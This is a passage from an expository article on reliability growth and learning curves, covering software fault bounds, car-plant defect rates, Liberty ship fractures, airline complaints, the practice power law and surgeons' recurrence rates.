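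The number of faults needed to sustain a power law can grow quickly. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew 11.7-fold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew only 3.6-fold, from 289 to 1,054 units of time. Mean time to failure therefore grew as testing time to the power of 0.53. If this pattern continued, ten times as much testing would bring the total to nearly 400 failures, almost all from faults that had not caused a failure before.

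### A worst case for N faults

Engineers seldom know how the rates of undiscovered faults are spread. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, set out a limit, which they had first derived in the 1990s, that requires only the number of faults. A fault with a high rate has probably gone by time t, and one with a very low rate does little harm even if it remains. The worst fault lies in between. Its contribution, λe^(−λt), is largest where the derivative with respect to λ is zero:

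(1 − λt)·e^(−λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t

At that rate the fault contributes 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so for N faults

r(t) ≤ N/(e·t)

For 100 faults and 10,000 hours of testing, the limit is 100/27,183, or 0.0037 failures an hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. This limit holds however the failure rates are distributed among the faults.

The limit falls as 1/t, but it is only an upper bound on the failure rate. The fault rates that give the highest failure rate at 10,000 hours don't give the highest at 20,000, so no fixed set of faults stays at the limit. In the 30-fault example, the actual failure rate between 100 and 10,000 hours is a third to two-fifths of the limit. Any power law with an exponent below 1 would eventually cross the limit, so it cannot continue indefinitely.

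The limit also applies to an average, so individual cases can exceed it. A single fault with the worst possible rate, 1/t, will have been removed by time t in 63% of cases. In the other 37%, it still causes failures at that rate, which is nearly three times the limit. With 100 faults, this variation mostly averages out.

Unusually, engineers can use this result before testing starts, if they can estimate N. Ladkin (2005) puts the best programming practice at about one fault per few thousand lines of code, so 100 faults would be realistic for a very well-written program of a few hundred thousand lines. The limit is discouraging for safety-critical systems. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and guaranteeing that by testing and repair could take 370 million hours for each fault present at the start.

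Adelard, the consultancy where Bishop and Bloomfield worked, reports that the limit appears to agree with a range of industrial and experimental data. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) makes one such comparison, using field records from a commercial teleswitch. Bishop set N at 50% more than the number of faults already found, which is an easier test than one that uses an estimate made in advance.

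### How real faults are spread

The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams, who in the 1980s studied the history of errors in IBM's mainframe operating systems. Some faults caused errors far more often than others. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. No single customer would find such a fault by testing, but it would cause an error about once a year across 5,000 machines.

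Brady, Anderson and Ball re-examined Adams's figures in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They found that the density of faults followed λ^(−1.5) at high rates and λ^(−1) at low ones. The formula above then gives an exponent of 0.5 early in testing, when the frequent faults dominate, and 1 later. The early value is well within Duane's range, and a finite stock of faults requires the later steepening.

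Brady and colleagues also argue that large systems in general should approach k/t. Their upper limit holds because each failure removes a fault and the number of faults is finite. Their claim that real systems come close to this limit is less certain, because it requires the faults to have widely varying failure rates. A system of 30 identical faults satisfies the same starting equation but improves exponentially, so the argument depends on Adams's data.

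A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve, may describe Adams's data better than a power law does. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) report this finding by Mullen in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* and suggest a reason for it. A computer reaches a faulty line of code only if a series of branches in the program goes a certain way, so the chance of reaching it is a product of many factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. When they checked this on a program of over 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, the rates of its known faults came close to the prediction. The same may be true of any machine that fails only when several conditions coincide.

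The width of the bell curve, σ, was between 2.6 and 3.5 for seven IBM and Stratus operating systems. At σ = 3, about two-thirds of faults have rates within a factor of 20 of the median. The resulting failure curve bends continuously. Its exponent rises from about 0.5 to 1 as testing time grows roughly 200-fold, and then keeps rising. Over any tenfold increase in testing time, the exponent changes by only about 0.2, so noisy data could easily look like a power law.

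Knowing the width σ also lowers the worst-case bound on the failure rate to N/(√(2π)·σ·t). For 100 faults, 10,000 hours and σ = 3, the bound is one failure every 750 hours instead of every 272.

Where failures do fall as k/t, making faults harder to trigger brings less benefit than one might expect. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, considers testers who cannot see a program's source code and so find every fault m times more slowly. Each fault now causes fewer failures, but it also survives longer. After t hours under these conditions the failure rate is

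(1/m)·k/(t/m) = k/t

and the two effects cancel.

### Failed repairs and untraced faults

All of this assumes that one failure is enough to remove a fault. If each repair succeeds with probability p, the fault disappears at rate pλ instead of λ, and the worst case becomes N/(p·e·t), which raises the line without changing its slope. According to Anderson, IBM fixed operating-system faults the eighth time that customers reported them. If each of the 100 faults in the earlier example needs eight failures before its repair, the worst case after 10,000 hours goes from one failure every 272 hours to one every 34.

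Finding a fault can be harder than repairing it. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) assumes that engineers who must reconstruct an aircraft software failure from flight recordings have a one-in-ten chance of removing the fault after each failure. A single fault then causes ten failures on average. If each attempt takes three months, the aircraft keep flying during that time, and airlines add ten units a month, the upper limit is 21 failures. These values are assumed, but they show how a growing fleet can increase the number of failures from a known problem before it is repaired.

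The failure rate has a floor when p is zero for some faults, either because nobody can trace them or because engineers can't fix the cause. These faults stay in the sum, so their combined rate is the floor. This is one explanation for the brief fall followed by a constant rate that Jones finds in most hardware tests in *Modeling Reliability Growth*. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a self-driving car has such a floor even with perfect software, because a tyre or an engine can still fail on a highway.

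But a constant failure rate does not prove that there is a floor. In the 30-fault example, the rare faults contribute 1.0 failures per 1,000 hours at the start and 0.9 after 1,000 hours. If they were the only faults, a team that stopped testing at 1,000 hours would see no clear improvement and might conclude that it had reached the floor, although every fault was repairable. To tell rare repairable faults from a real floor, the team would need to run a much longer test or investigate what caused each failure.

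### New faults and new conditions

A repair can also make the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the damage from a bad repair has no upper limit, since the new fault may cause failures more often than the old one did. On a chart, the failure rate jumps and then declines again. If each repair adds q new faults on average, the system will have N/(1 − q) faults over its lifetime. Brady and colleagues mention a model in which each failure removes a net 0.85 faults, which means about 18% more failures in total. If q reaches 1, repairs add faults as fast as they remove them, so the system never runs out of faults.

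Developers also add faults when they add features. Suppose they introduce α new faults per hour of operation. If every fault causes one failure and then disappears, the failure rate eventually settles at α, where faults disappear as fast as they are added. This is a different kind of floor, which more operating hours cannot lower, however rare the individual faults are. If developers add new code faster, the failure rate rises. Anderson expects much commercial software to reach roughly this balance, with the newest code causing most of the failures.

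A change in how people use the system can raise the failure rate without adding any faults, because it changes the λᵢ. Bishop (2002) gives the example of a tiny program with a main segment and two branches, all of equal length. Testers send 99% of runs down one branch, so they rarely trigger any faults in the other. If customers then use the branches equally, the worst-case failure rate rises 17-fold. If the testers had split their runs evenly, a later shift to 99% and 1% would have left the worst-case rate unchanged.

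The teleswitch records may contain a real example. Reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of accumulated use, and Bishop suggests that the switch may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point. The resulting rise in failures should be temporary if engineers keep making repairs under the new conditions, and the original limit should eventually hold again. Brady and colleagues have seen the same thing in their own software development, where one debugging team reaches the point of finding very little and then another tester quickly finds several important faults.

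### Interdependent designs

The cost curve has a separate explanation that doesn't involve faults. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a design made of many components, where changing one component affects the costs of d components, including itself. At each attempt, the designer picks a component, draws new random costs for all d affected components, and keeps the change only if the total cost of those d components falls.

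With d = 1 and costs drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a component that now costs c has a probability c of improving, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. The cost therefore falls at a rate of about c²/2 per attempt, which leads to a 1/t curve. With larger d, all the new costs must be low together, and the chance of that shrinks roughly as c^d. The cost then follows

c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

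where t counts attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γd = 3, the exponent is one-third and the learning rate about 21%, a common figure for costs. The number of components doesn't affect the exponent, but their connections do. Where a few heavily connected components hold back the rest, they set the long-run pace, and the total cost may stay flat for long periods between sudden drops.

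McNerney and colleagues intend the model for performance in general as well as cost. Like its cost, a machine's failure rate is a sum over its parts, so the formula could apply to a team that tries out new designs blindly and keeps the more reliable ones. But while the team can learn what a new part costs almost at once, it has to run the part to learn how often it fails. If every trial must last about as long as the current mean time between failures, trials get longer as the machine improves. The exponent then drops from 1/(γd) when experience is counted in trials to 1/(γd + 1) when it is counted in test hours, for example from one-third to one-quarter. The team can avoid much of this loss by abandoning bad designs after their first few failures.

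In most repair work, however, a failure gives engineers a clue to what went wrong, so they don't have to search blindly, and they can correct that fault without redesigning everything around it. The exponent then depends on the spread of fault rates, and there is no reason to expect it to equal 1/(γd). Interdependence still matters because a repair to one part may cause faults in others, which raises q. A tightly connected machine could therefore improve with the same exponent as a simpler one but have more failures along the way. If each repair created another fault on average, the machine would not improve at all.

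## Factory quality: defects, repairs and ship fractures

Wright counted the labour hours that went into each airplane. A factory can count defects in the same way, and a busy production line makes enough units to show the shape of the curve clearly. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) reports that researchers have found learning curves for defects and waste as well as for cost. It is less clear whether products with fewer factory defects also fail less often in use.

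### One car plant, one year

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed a major carmaker's assembly plant through a model year in which the plant built about 190,000 cars. The company had just redesigned the car for the first time in six model years. It had also rearranged the assembly line, bought new equipment and organised the workers into teams, so in many ways the plant was starting again. Software tracked each car through several hundred operations, down to the torque applied to a bolt, and recorded any that went wrong. Each counted as a defect, even if a worker corrected it later on the line.

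In mid-August, when regular production began, the plant averaged about 70 defects per car. Eight weeks later it averaged about 20, and by the end of the model year about 10. A power law in cumulative output fits the weekly data with an exponent of 0.284 and the daily data with an exponent of 0.301. These correspond to learning rates of 18% and 19%, which means defects per car roughly halve with each tenfold increase in cumulative output. The fits account for 96% of the variation in the weekly data and 94% in the daily data.

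A single curve covers both the steep fall in defects and the slow decline after it, so the slowdown doesn't mean that the plant had run out of things to fix. Cumulative output grew 100-fold in the first eight weeks, which at an exponent of 0.284 should cut defects from 70 to 19. If the plant had built about 10,000 cars by then, output grew another 19-fold over the rest of the year, which should cut defects to about 8.

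The rounded figures of 70, 20 and 10 defects per car are also consistent with a floor. Levitt and colleagues fitted curves without one, but a curve with a floor of three defects per car and an exponent of 0.30 would reproduce those figures almost exactly. The two curves would differ little over the life of the car model. After six years of production at the same rate, when the company would probably be redesigning the car again, the plant would average 5.8 defects per car without the floor and 7.1 with it.

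Even if the defect rate had no floor, the plant could not realistically reach one defect per car through more output alone. At this exponent, cutting defects per car tenfold takes about 2,150 times as much experience, or some 410 million cars, which is more than 2,000 years of production.

### Output or time

Levitt and colleagues tested whether defects were simply falling with time by adding a steady weekly or daily trend to the regression. The exponent rose to 0.33 in the weekly data and 0.36 in the daily data, whereas it should have shrunk if time were responsible for the improvement. The estimated trend was an increase in defects of about 0.7% a week at any given level of experience.

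This case separates experience from time better than most experience curves can. Sahal warned that time can imitate experience when cumulative output grows exponentially, but here it shot up for two months and then grew far more slowly in percentage terms. However, the test only rules out a steady percentage decline per week. Once the line was running at a roughly constant speed, cumulative output grew almost in proportion to the number of weeks, so from then on a power law in weeks would look much like a power law in cars.

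Falling defects may also have caused output to rise. Levitt and colleagues point out that a firm with a new product has good reason to spend much of its time solving problems at first, and to speed up production as it solves them. To check whether managers were giving more work to whichever shift had fewer defects, they used each shift's cumulative output to predict the other's, and the results hardly changed. That check can't rule out that managers sped up the whole plant as quality improved.

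### New workers and new models

The plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first. Its workers were new, and they trained by watching the first shift for a week. The second shift started with slightly fewer defects per car than the first shift had at the time, and it averaged 5–10% fewer over the year. If the improvement had depended on the skill of the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with around 70 defects per car, as the first shift did.

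So most of the improvement must have come from something both shifts shared, such as better-adjusted tools or redesigned workstations. Workers noted problems on a team whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round to fix those they could at reasonable cost. In the 2013 version of the study, Levitt and colleagues conclude that the plant's workers were an important channel for the knowledge but did not retain most of it. Consistent with this, keeping absences at the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced average defects by only about 1%.

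The reduction in defects did not fully carry over to new models. In mid-December, after defects on the original car had fallen by 85%, the plant began making a second car on the same platform. The second car's defect rate started much higher than the first car's rate at the time, though lower than the first car's had started. It took four weeks to fall to the first car's level. A third car, a specialised version of the first, arrived 13 weeks after the second, and its defect rate never fell to that of the other two. Over the last 12 weeks of the year, the third car averaged about 16 defects, against about 8 for each of the others.

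Defects on the first car also rose when new models were introduced, by about 8% while the second car went into production and by almost 30% while the third did. The third car's launch had no clear effect on defects in the second, which was less closely related to it than the first was. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the launch drew attention and resources away from the model most like it. When the second shift started, the first shift's defects were also about 15% higher for three weeks.

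The exponents vary with whose experience the analyst counts.

| Defects counted | Experience counted | Exponent, weekly data | Exponent, daily data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cars | All cars | 0.284 | 0.301 |
| First shift | First shift's output | 0.318 | 0.324 |
| Second shift | Second shift's output | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| First model | First model's output | 0.331 | 0.355 |
| Second model | Second model's output | 0.188 | 0.204 |
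| Third model | Third model's output | 0.214 | 0.236 |

The second shift had the fewest defects, yet measured against its own output, it appeared to learn slowly or hardly at all. It began with seven weeks of other people's corrections already in place, so its defect rate stayed flat for several weeks while its own output rose quickly from zero. The same could happen with any new machine or team that benefits from an older one's experience.

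In the first third of the year, one-fifth of the stations on the line produced about 90% of the defects. Defect rates then fell by similar percentages at good and bad stations alike, and just over half of the worst fifth early in the year were still in the worst fifth at the end. If each station had had a single fault, and engineers had removed faults one by one as they appeared, the worst stations should have improved far more than the rest. A bad station evidently had many causes of trouble, or one that was hard to remove. The similar percentage declines also help to explain why the plant's total followed such a straight line. As Asher pointed out for costs, a sum follows a straight line only if its parts have the same slope.

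Levitt and colleagues also tested whether the plant got better at stopping one defect from causing others. A defect on one car tends to cause more on the cars behind it, because a worker who stops to fix it has less time for the next car. On average, one extra defect led to a tenth of a defect on the following car, and the effect remained detectable for at least 15 cars. It was as large at the end of the year as at the beginning, so the plant's improvement came from preventing defects in the first place.

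### Forgetting

The upward time trend led Levitt and colleagues to suspect that the plant was losing some of what it had learned. They fitted a model in which only a fraction δ of accumulated experience E survives from one period to the next, while new output q adds to it:

E(next) = δ·(E + q)

They estimated δ, the share of experience retained, at 0.965 per week from the weekly data and 0.985 per working day from the daily data. At those rates, the plant would lose roughly 3–7% of its experience every week. Without new production, only 3–20% would remain after a 45-week model year.

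Forgetting on this scale would set a floor on defects. If output is constant, E stops growing when each week's loss equals each week's gain, at about 28 weeks' worth of output on the weekly estimate and 13 on the daily one. Defects would then stop falling, however many more cars the plant built. Doubling weekly output would lower the floor by about a fifth, and a slowdown would raise it, much as labour hours per B-17 rose when Boeing's Seattle plant cut back in late 1944.

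The evidence for forgetting is not strong, though. The weekly estimate has a standard error of 0.023, so it is compatible with no forgetting. The daily estimate is much more precise, but a simple time trend fits the daily data about as well as the model does. Defects were highest on Mondays, which is consistent with people forgetting over the weekend, but Levitt and colleagues think the gap is big enough to suggest that Mondays have other problems too.

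Results from other industries conflict on how much knowledge is lost over time. Egelman and colleagues report that several earlier studies found substantial forgetting, while others found little or none. They found no loss of knowledge in ten years of weekly records from an overseas plant making high-technology hardware, although they measured productivity, not defects. They also found that experience passed quickly from older to newer generations of the same product, but that large numbers of customised versions reduced productivity.

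### From the factory to the repair shop

Reported defects may fall because workers stop reporting them, but the carmaker also had an independent check. Its auditors chose 15 to 20 finished cars a day and checked hundreds of details. They gave one point for a slightly uneven gap beside the bonnet and 20 points for headlights that failed to come on. Average scores fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, as did the defects in the line's own records, and the most serious defects declined fastest. The improvement was therefore real and reached the cars that customers bought.

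Warranty payments show a much weaker link between factory defects and breakdowns. Comparing cars built in the same week, Levitt and colleagues found that each extra defect on the line was associated with 47.6 cents more in warranty payments, so 60 fewer defects per car would correspond to $28.56 less. They could follow each car for at most a year, which leaves out most of the failures that matter to owners.

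Those later failures may not follow the factory's curve, because they take much longer to appear. A worker on the line sees a loose bolt within minutes, and the factory can correct the problem before it builds another thousand cars. If a part wears out after three years, the manufacturer doesn't learn about the defect until then. Doubling production in the meantime puts twice as many of those parts on the road but doesn't reveal the defect any sooner. Engineers may be able to make full use of what they learn only when they design the next model.

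The factory curve would also be hard to see in annual repair figures. The plant made only about 5% of the year's cars in the eight weeks when defects fell fastest. At an exponent of 0.3, the average car would have about 14 defects in the first year and about 9 in the second. At 47.6 cents per defect, early warranty payments would differ by less than $3 per car, and the effect of design differences could easily be larger.

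### Ships that cost less and cracked more

The American Liberty ships of the Second World War are one of the most famous examples of a cost curve. Sixteen shipyards delivered 2,580 of these standard cargo ships in four years. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, and the record low was 406,000. Allen Searle, writing in 1945, found that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output cut the hours per ship by 12–24%. Twenty years later, Leonard Rapping found that experience still had an effect after controlling for calendar time. The economist Robert Lucas called the records the best evidence he knew of on the subject, mainly because the experiment seemed clean.

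Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used archival records and found that the shipyards' capital grew substantially. Earlier researchers had missed this because they measured a yard's capital by its number of building berths, which hardly changed. Calship's first two authorisations covered only a third of what the yard eventually invested, and the rest paid for prefabrication buildings, welding equipment and bigger cranes. Cumulative investment and cumulative output were so closely correlated (0.91 in logarithms) that either could stand in for the other. In Rapping's equation, cumulative output has a coefficient of 0.30 at Calship, and when Thompson replaced it with cumulative investment, the coefficient was 0.34.

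One might argue that managers learned from experience what to buy. The vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission, which ran the programme, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Thompson answers that the main expansions followed new orders, which came after events such as the attack on Pearl Harbor and the losses to submarines in the Atlantic.

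The ships also became more prone to fracture. On 16 January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, one day old, broke in two in calm water at its dock in Oregon. Ten Liberty ships had already suffered fractures that sank or endangered them. By June 1946 the number was 103, and another 291 had less dangerous cracks. Of the 306 standard Liberty ships that Calship built, 63 eventually cracked, 19 of them seriously.

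Among these 306 ships, Thompson found that those built in fewer labour hours were more likely to crack, after adjusting for time in service and later design changes. Among ships begun before May 1943, direct labour fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, and the predicted chance of a fracture within two and a half years rose from about zero to almost one in three. The relationship held when Thompson also adjusted for the date work began or the ship's place in the production sequence, so it doesn't simply reflect a general decline over time.

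A plausible reason is that yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders saved time by filling joints with loose metal and covering it with a thin weld, which left the joints weak. The agency that coordinated safety inspections had also told yards in early 1942 to put early completion ahead of full durability. Still, labour hours are only a rough guide to workmanship, because the figures don't distinguish hours saved by poor welding from hours saved by better equipment, such as a crane.

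Over the same run of ships, labour hours fell rapidly while the fracture record got worse. The fracture risk fell after the Maritime Commission ordered design changes in early 1943, by which time Calship had started about 180 ships. For a ship that took 350,000 hours to build, the predicted chance of cracking fell from a third to about a tenth. The yard could see its labour savings at once, but it learned about the cracks only after the ships had gone into service.

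The fractures offset little of the saving in labour. Thompson estimates that their expected cost never exceeded 3% of the labour in the first ship. This estimate relies on guesses, such as 150,000 hours of repairs and two months of lost service for a serious fracture, but Thompson argues that no plausible guess would make the share large. The estimate does not include the value of sailors' lives. A manager who considered only cost would have had little reason to slow production.

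The 1997 paper concludes that capital, the unfinished state of the yard during its first year, and a few smaller factors explain the whole improvement, with none left to attribute to learning. Its method makes that conclusion very hard to avoid. Thompson assumes that the completion of the yard caused all of the improvement over the first twenty ships. For the later ships, the preferred equation uses cumulative output to predict the amount of capital and has no separate term for experience, so any effect of learning would appear as an effect of capital. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Thompson 2001) is more cautious. It reports that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on capital, and that the yards achieved part of the productivity gain by letting quality fall.

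### Complaints

Some records of failure depend on what customers expect. *Organizational Learning Curves for Customer Dissatisfaction* (Lapré and Tsikriktsis, 2006) defines dissatisfaction as the gap between the service customers expected and the service they think they received. If an airline improves, its passengers may come to expect more, and the gap can widen again. The paper therefore predicted that complaints would follow a U shape, falling and then rising as an airline gained operating experience. Quarterly complaints against the ten largest American airlines from 1987 to 1998 strongly supported the prediction.

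A rising complaint rate could also mean that service was getting worse. To find out, Lapré (2011), in *Reducing customer dissatisfaction*, split the complaint rate into two factors:

complaints per passenger = service failures per passenger × complaints per service failure

If failures halve but passengers become three times as likely to complain about each one, complaints rise by 50%. Using 11 years of data on nine major airlines, Lapré attributed both the U shape and the differences between the airlines' curves to passengers' readiness to complain to a third party after a failure.

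## Human skill: practice times and surgical failures

Psychologists were fitting curves to individual practice ten years before Wright published the figures for airplanes. The power law of practice goes back to a 1926 paper on motor learning by G. S. Snoddy. It states that the time a person needs for a task falls as a power of the number of times the person has done it:

T(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of trials and c is the floor. E. R. F. W. Crossman used the law in a 1959 study of cigar making, and by the 1980s psychologists had proposed several mechanisms to explain it.

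Apart from the floor, this is Wright's law with one person in place of a factory and minutes in place of labour hours. Unlike time or cost, an error rate cannot exceed 100%. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* points out that a plain power law with an exponent of 0.1 gives an error probability of 1.07 after half a unit of practice (t = 0.5). Replacing t with t + 1 fixes this by making the curve start at 100% and fall.

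### Averages of unlike learners

In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and D. J. K. Mewhort argued that the power law holds for groups but not for individuals, whose response times fitted an exponential curve better. On that curve, each trial removes the same percentage of the time that practice could still save. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier support for a power law as an artefact of averaging over participants.

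The same thing can happen with errors. Suppose three students start with every answer wrong. In each session the fast learner eliminates half of the remaining errors, the middle learner 15% and the slow learner 4%. The last column gives a simple power law for comparison.

| Sessions t | Fast learner | Middle learner | Slow learner | Average | 4/(t + 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
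| 2 | 25% | 72% | 92% | 63% | 67% |
| 5 | 3% | 44% | 82% | 43% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 66% | 29% | 29% |
| 20 | 0% | 4% | 44% | 16% | 17% |
| 40 | 0% | 0.2% | 20% | 6.6% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 4.8% |

Over the first 20 sessions, the average stays within four percentage points of the power law, while the best single exponential starting from 100% is off by about 11 points at its worst. Yet none of the students is slowing down. Like the failure curve of a machine with common and rare faults, the average bends because the slow learner makes a growing share of the remaining errors, reaching 92% by session 20.

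The difference matters once a forecast goes beyond the data. The power law predicts that cutting the error rate tenfold after session 20 will take another 216 sessions, while the three students need about 54. By session 160 the power law predicts an error rate of 2.4%, roughly 50 times the true average. Conversely, if each student followed a power law, a forecaster who fitted an exponential would expect the errors to vanish far too soon. Group averages from the first 20 sessions can't show which case applies, but separate records for each student could.

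*Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves the general result. Each learner's error probability is e^(−μt), and the learning speeds μ vary from person to person. If they follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape b and a scale s, the average over many learners is

(1 + s·t)^(−b)

This is a power law whose exponent is the shape parameter of the distribution. The comparison column in the table is the case b = 1, s = 1/4. Only a gamma distribution gives exactly this formula, but other distributions give similar curves. If learning speeds are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or follow half of a bell curve, the average soon approaches a curve proportional to 1/t. The average is exponential only if everyone learns at the same speed.

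In simulated experiments with 20 learning episodes, a power law fitted the average better than an exponential did once there were more than a few learners. The exponential fitted larger groups better only when the learners' speeds were nearly equal.

The proof relies on some learners being very slow. If everyone improves by at least some minimum percentage per session, as in the table, the average must eventually become exponential too. The proof also does not account for differences in where people start and where they stop improving. The paper acknowledges that other processes can produce a power law, so the proof does not show that every power law is an artefact.

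Tracking one person may not avoid the problem. A student learning foreign vocabulary finds some words much harder than others, so the student's score is an average over items with different learning speeds. Later work on response times has also moved away from a simple exponential. In both traditional curves, improvement is fastest at the start and then slows steadily, but actual learning sometimes clearly doesn't follow this pattern. *Refining the Law of Practice* reports that a delayed exponential, in which improvement starts slowly, did best in a clear majority of the experimental tasks.

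### Faster surgeons and cleaner operations

Surgeons' speed and failure rates need not improve together. OncLive, a cancer news outlet, reports on three surgeons who removed cancerous prostates using robotic instruments they controlled. Their average operating time fell from about three hours to two, but stopped improving after 750 cases. The failure measure was the positive surgical margin, meaning cancer cells at the cut edge of the removed tissue, which suggests that some may remain in the patient. The surgeons needed more than 1,600 cases to bring the rate of positive margins below 10%, over twice as many as it took for their operating time to level off.

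Whether the cancer comes back matters more to patients. Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2007), in *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy*, studied 7,765 men who had their prostates removed by one of 72 surgeons at four American academic hospitals between 1987 and 2003. For each patient, they counted how many of these operations the surgeon had already done. They defined recurrence as a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) above 0.4 nanograms per millilitre, followed by a higher reading. PSA is a protein that should almost disappear from the blood once the prostate is gone.

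After adjustment for the severity of the cancer, the estimated chance of recurrence within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250. The difference was 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.1). The curve began to level off at about 250 operations.

Between those two points, the recurrence rate falls with an exponent of 0.16, or a learning rate of about 10%. This exponent is far below those for car defects or prototype tests. At this pace, cutting the recurrence rate tenfold would take 1.8 million times as much experience, which no surgeon could accumulate.

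The levelling off is weaker evidence of a floor than it looks, because a power law with no floor would also look almost flat on an ordinary chart. With an exponent of 0.16, recurrence would fall only from 10.7% at 250 operations to 9.0% at 750 and 8.0% at 1,500. The confidence interval at 250 operations runs from 7.1% to 15.9%, which includes all three values. Better evidence comes from which patients relapsed.

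### Failures that skill can't remove

*Effects of pathologic stage on the learning curve for radical prostatectomy* (2008) reanalysed the same 7,765 patients, fitting separate curves for men whose prostate cancer was still confined to the organ at surgery and men whose cancer had grown beyond it. The share without a recurrence after five years approached 100% for the most experienced surgeons when the cancer was confined, but levelled off at about 70% when it was locally advanced. The paper concludes that surgery alone can't cure about a third of men with locally advanced cancer, and that recurrence in men with confined cancer is mainly due to inadequate technique.

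Removing the whole prostate should cure cancer that is confined to it, but even a perfect operation leaves behind any cancer cells that have already spread elsewhere in the body. A single recurrence rate therefore combines failures that practice can prevent with failures it cannot. Vickers, Savage and colleagues (2009), in *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy*, attribute the plateau in the original curve to cancer that had already spread, and note that recurrence in organ-confined cases approached zero only for surgeons with 1,500 or more operations.

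The lowest relapse rate surgeons can achieve depends on their mix of patients. According to Patient Care Online, cancer had grown beyond the prostate in 24% of the most experienced surgeons' patients and 33% of the least experienced surgeons' patients. If 30% of such patients relapse whatever the surgeon does, and all other relapses are avoidable, the lowest possible rate for the whole series is roughly between 7.2% and 9.9%.

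| Assumed floor | Removable recurrences at 10 operations | Removable recurrences at 250 operations | Exponent of the removable part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9% | 10.7% | 0.16 |
| 7.2% | 10.7% | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| 9.9% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.72 |

With either floor, surgeons remove avoidable failures at a rate comparable to a prototype-testing programme's. The calculation can't determine which exponent is right, because a difference of less than three points in the floor doubles the exponent. But it does show that 0.16 is a poor measure of how fast surgeons learn, because that figure depends just as much on how many of their patients arrive too late for surgery to cure.

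The floor can therefore move without any surgeon becoming more skilled. Earlier detection lowers it because more patients have surgery while the cancer is still confined to the prostate. An effective additional treatment for cells outside the prostate would also lower it, but more operations of the same kind would not.

### Which patients, which surgeons, which years

The difference in patients is also the most obvious alternative explanation for the curve. If the least experienced surgeons saw nine percentage points more cases of advanced cancer, and 30% of those relapse regardless of the surgeon, their overall recurrence rate would be about 2.7 points higher even if they operated just as well. Vickers and colleagues adjusted for clinical and tumour characteristics, but patients may differ in ways that weren't recorded. Referral can also have the opposite effect. In a later series of robotic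 operations, the more experienced surgeons treated the more aggressive cancers, so unadjusted figures would understate their skill.

Changes over time could be mistaken for effects of experience here too. PSA screening spread during the study period, so later patients tended to have earlier-stage cancers, and surgeons had more experience in later years. The results held when the analysis included only patients operated on after 1995, by which time the shift to earlier-stage cancers was largely complete.

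Poor surgeons may also give up. Vickers and Cronin (2010), in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve*, explain that a less capable surgeon who cannot build up a practice contributes cases to the start of the curve but not to the end. The average then improves as bad surgeons drop out, even if nobody gets better. To check for this effect, the team repeated the analysis using only surgeons who had completed at least 100 operations. The 2007 study reports that its main result held in its sensitivity checks.

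The curve still averages over surgeons who differ greatly. Vickers and Cronin report that recurrence rates varied between surgeons even at the same level of experience. Surgeons without fellowship training, a period of specialist training after qualification, started with results similar to their fellowship-trained colleagues' but did not improve. The smooth group curve therefore describes neither kind of surgeon. Those who never improve also limit how far the group's average recurrence rate can fall, although in this case better training might remove that limit.

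Individual curves can't easily replace the group curve. A surgeon whose first 50 patients have a 15% recurrence rate will see seven or eight recurrences, many of which will take years to appear. That is about as many failures as in NIST's prototype test, and too few for a precise estimate.

### Keyhole surgery

Vickers and colleagues then looked for the same curve in laparoscopic surgery, in which the surgeon works through small incisions with a camera and long instruments. They analysed 4,702 patients treated by 29 surgeons at seven hospitals in Europe and North America. More experience again meant fewer recurrences, but the curve had a different shape.

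| Patients | 10 earlier operations | 250 | 750 | Exponent, 10 to 250 | Exponent, 250 to 750 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open surgery, all | 17.9% | 10.7% | – | 0.16 | – |
| Laparoscopic, all | 17% | 16% | 9% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Laparoscopic, leaving out one surgeon who changed hospitals | 16.3% | 11.0% | 7.1% | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Laparoscopic, low-risk cancers only | 11.7% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 0.14 | 0.87 |

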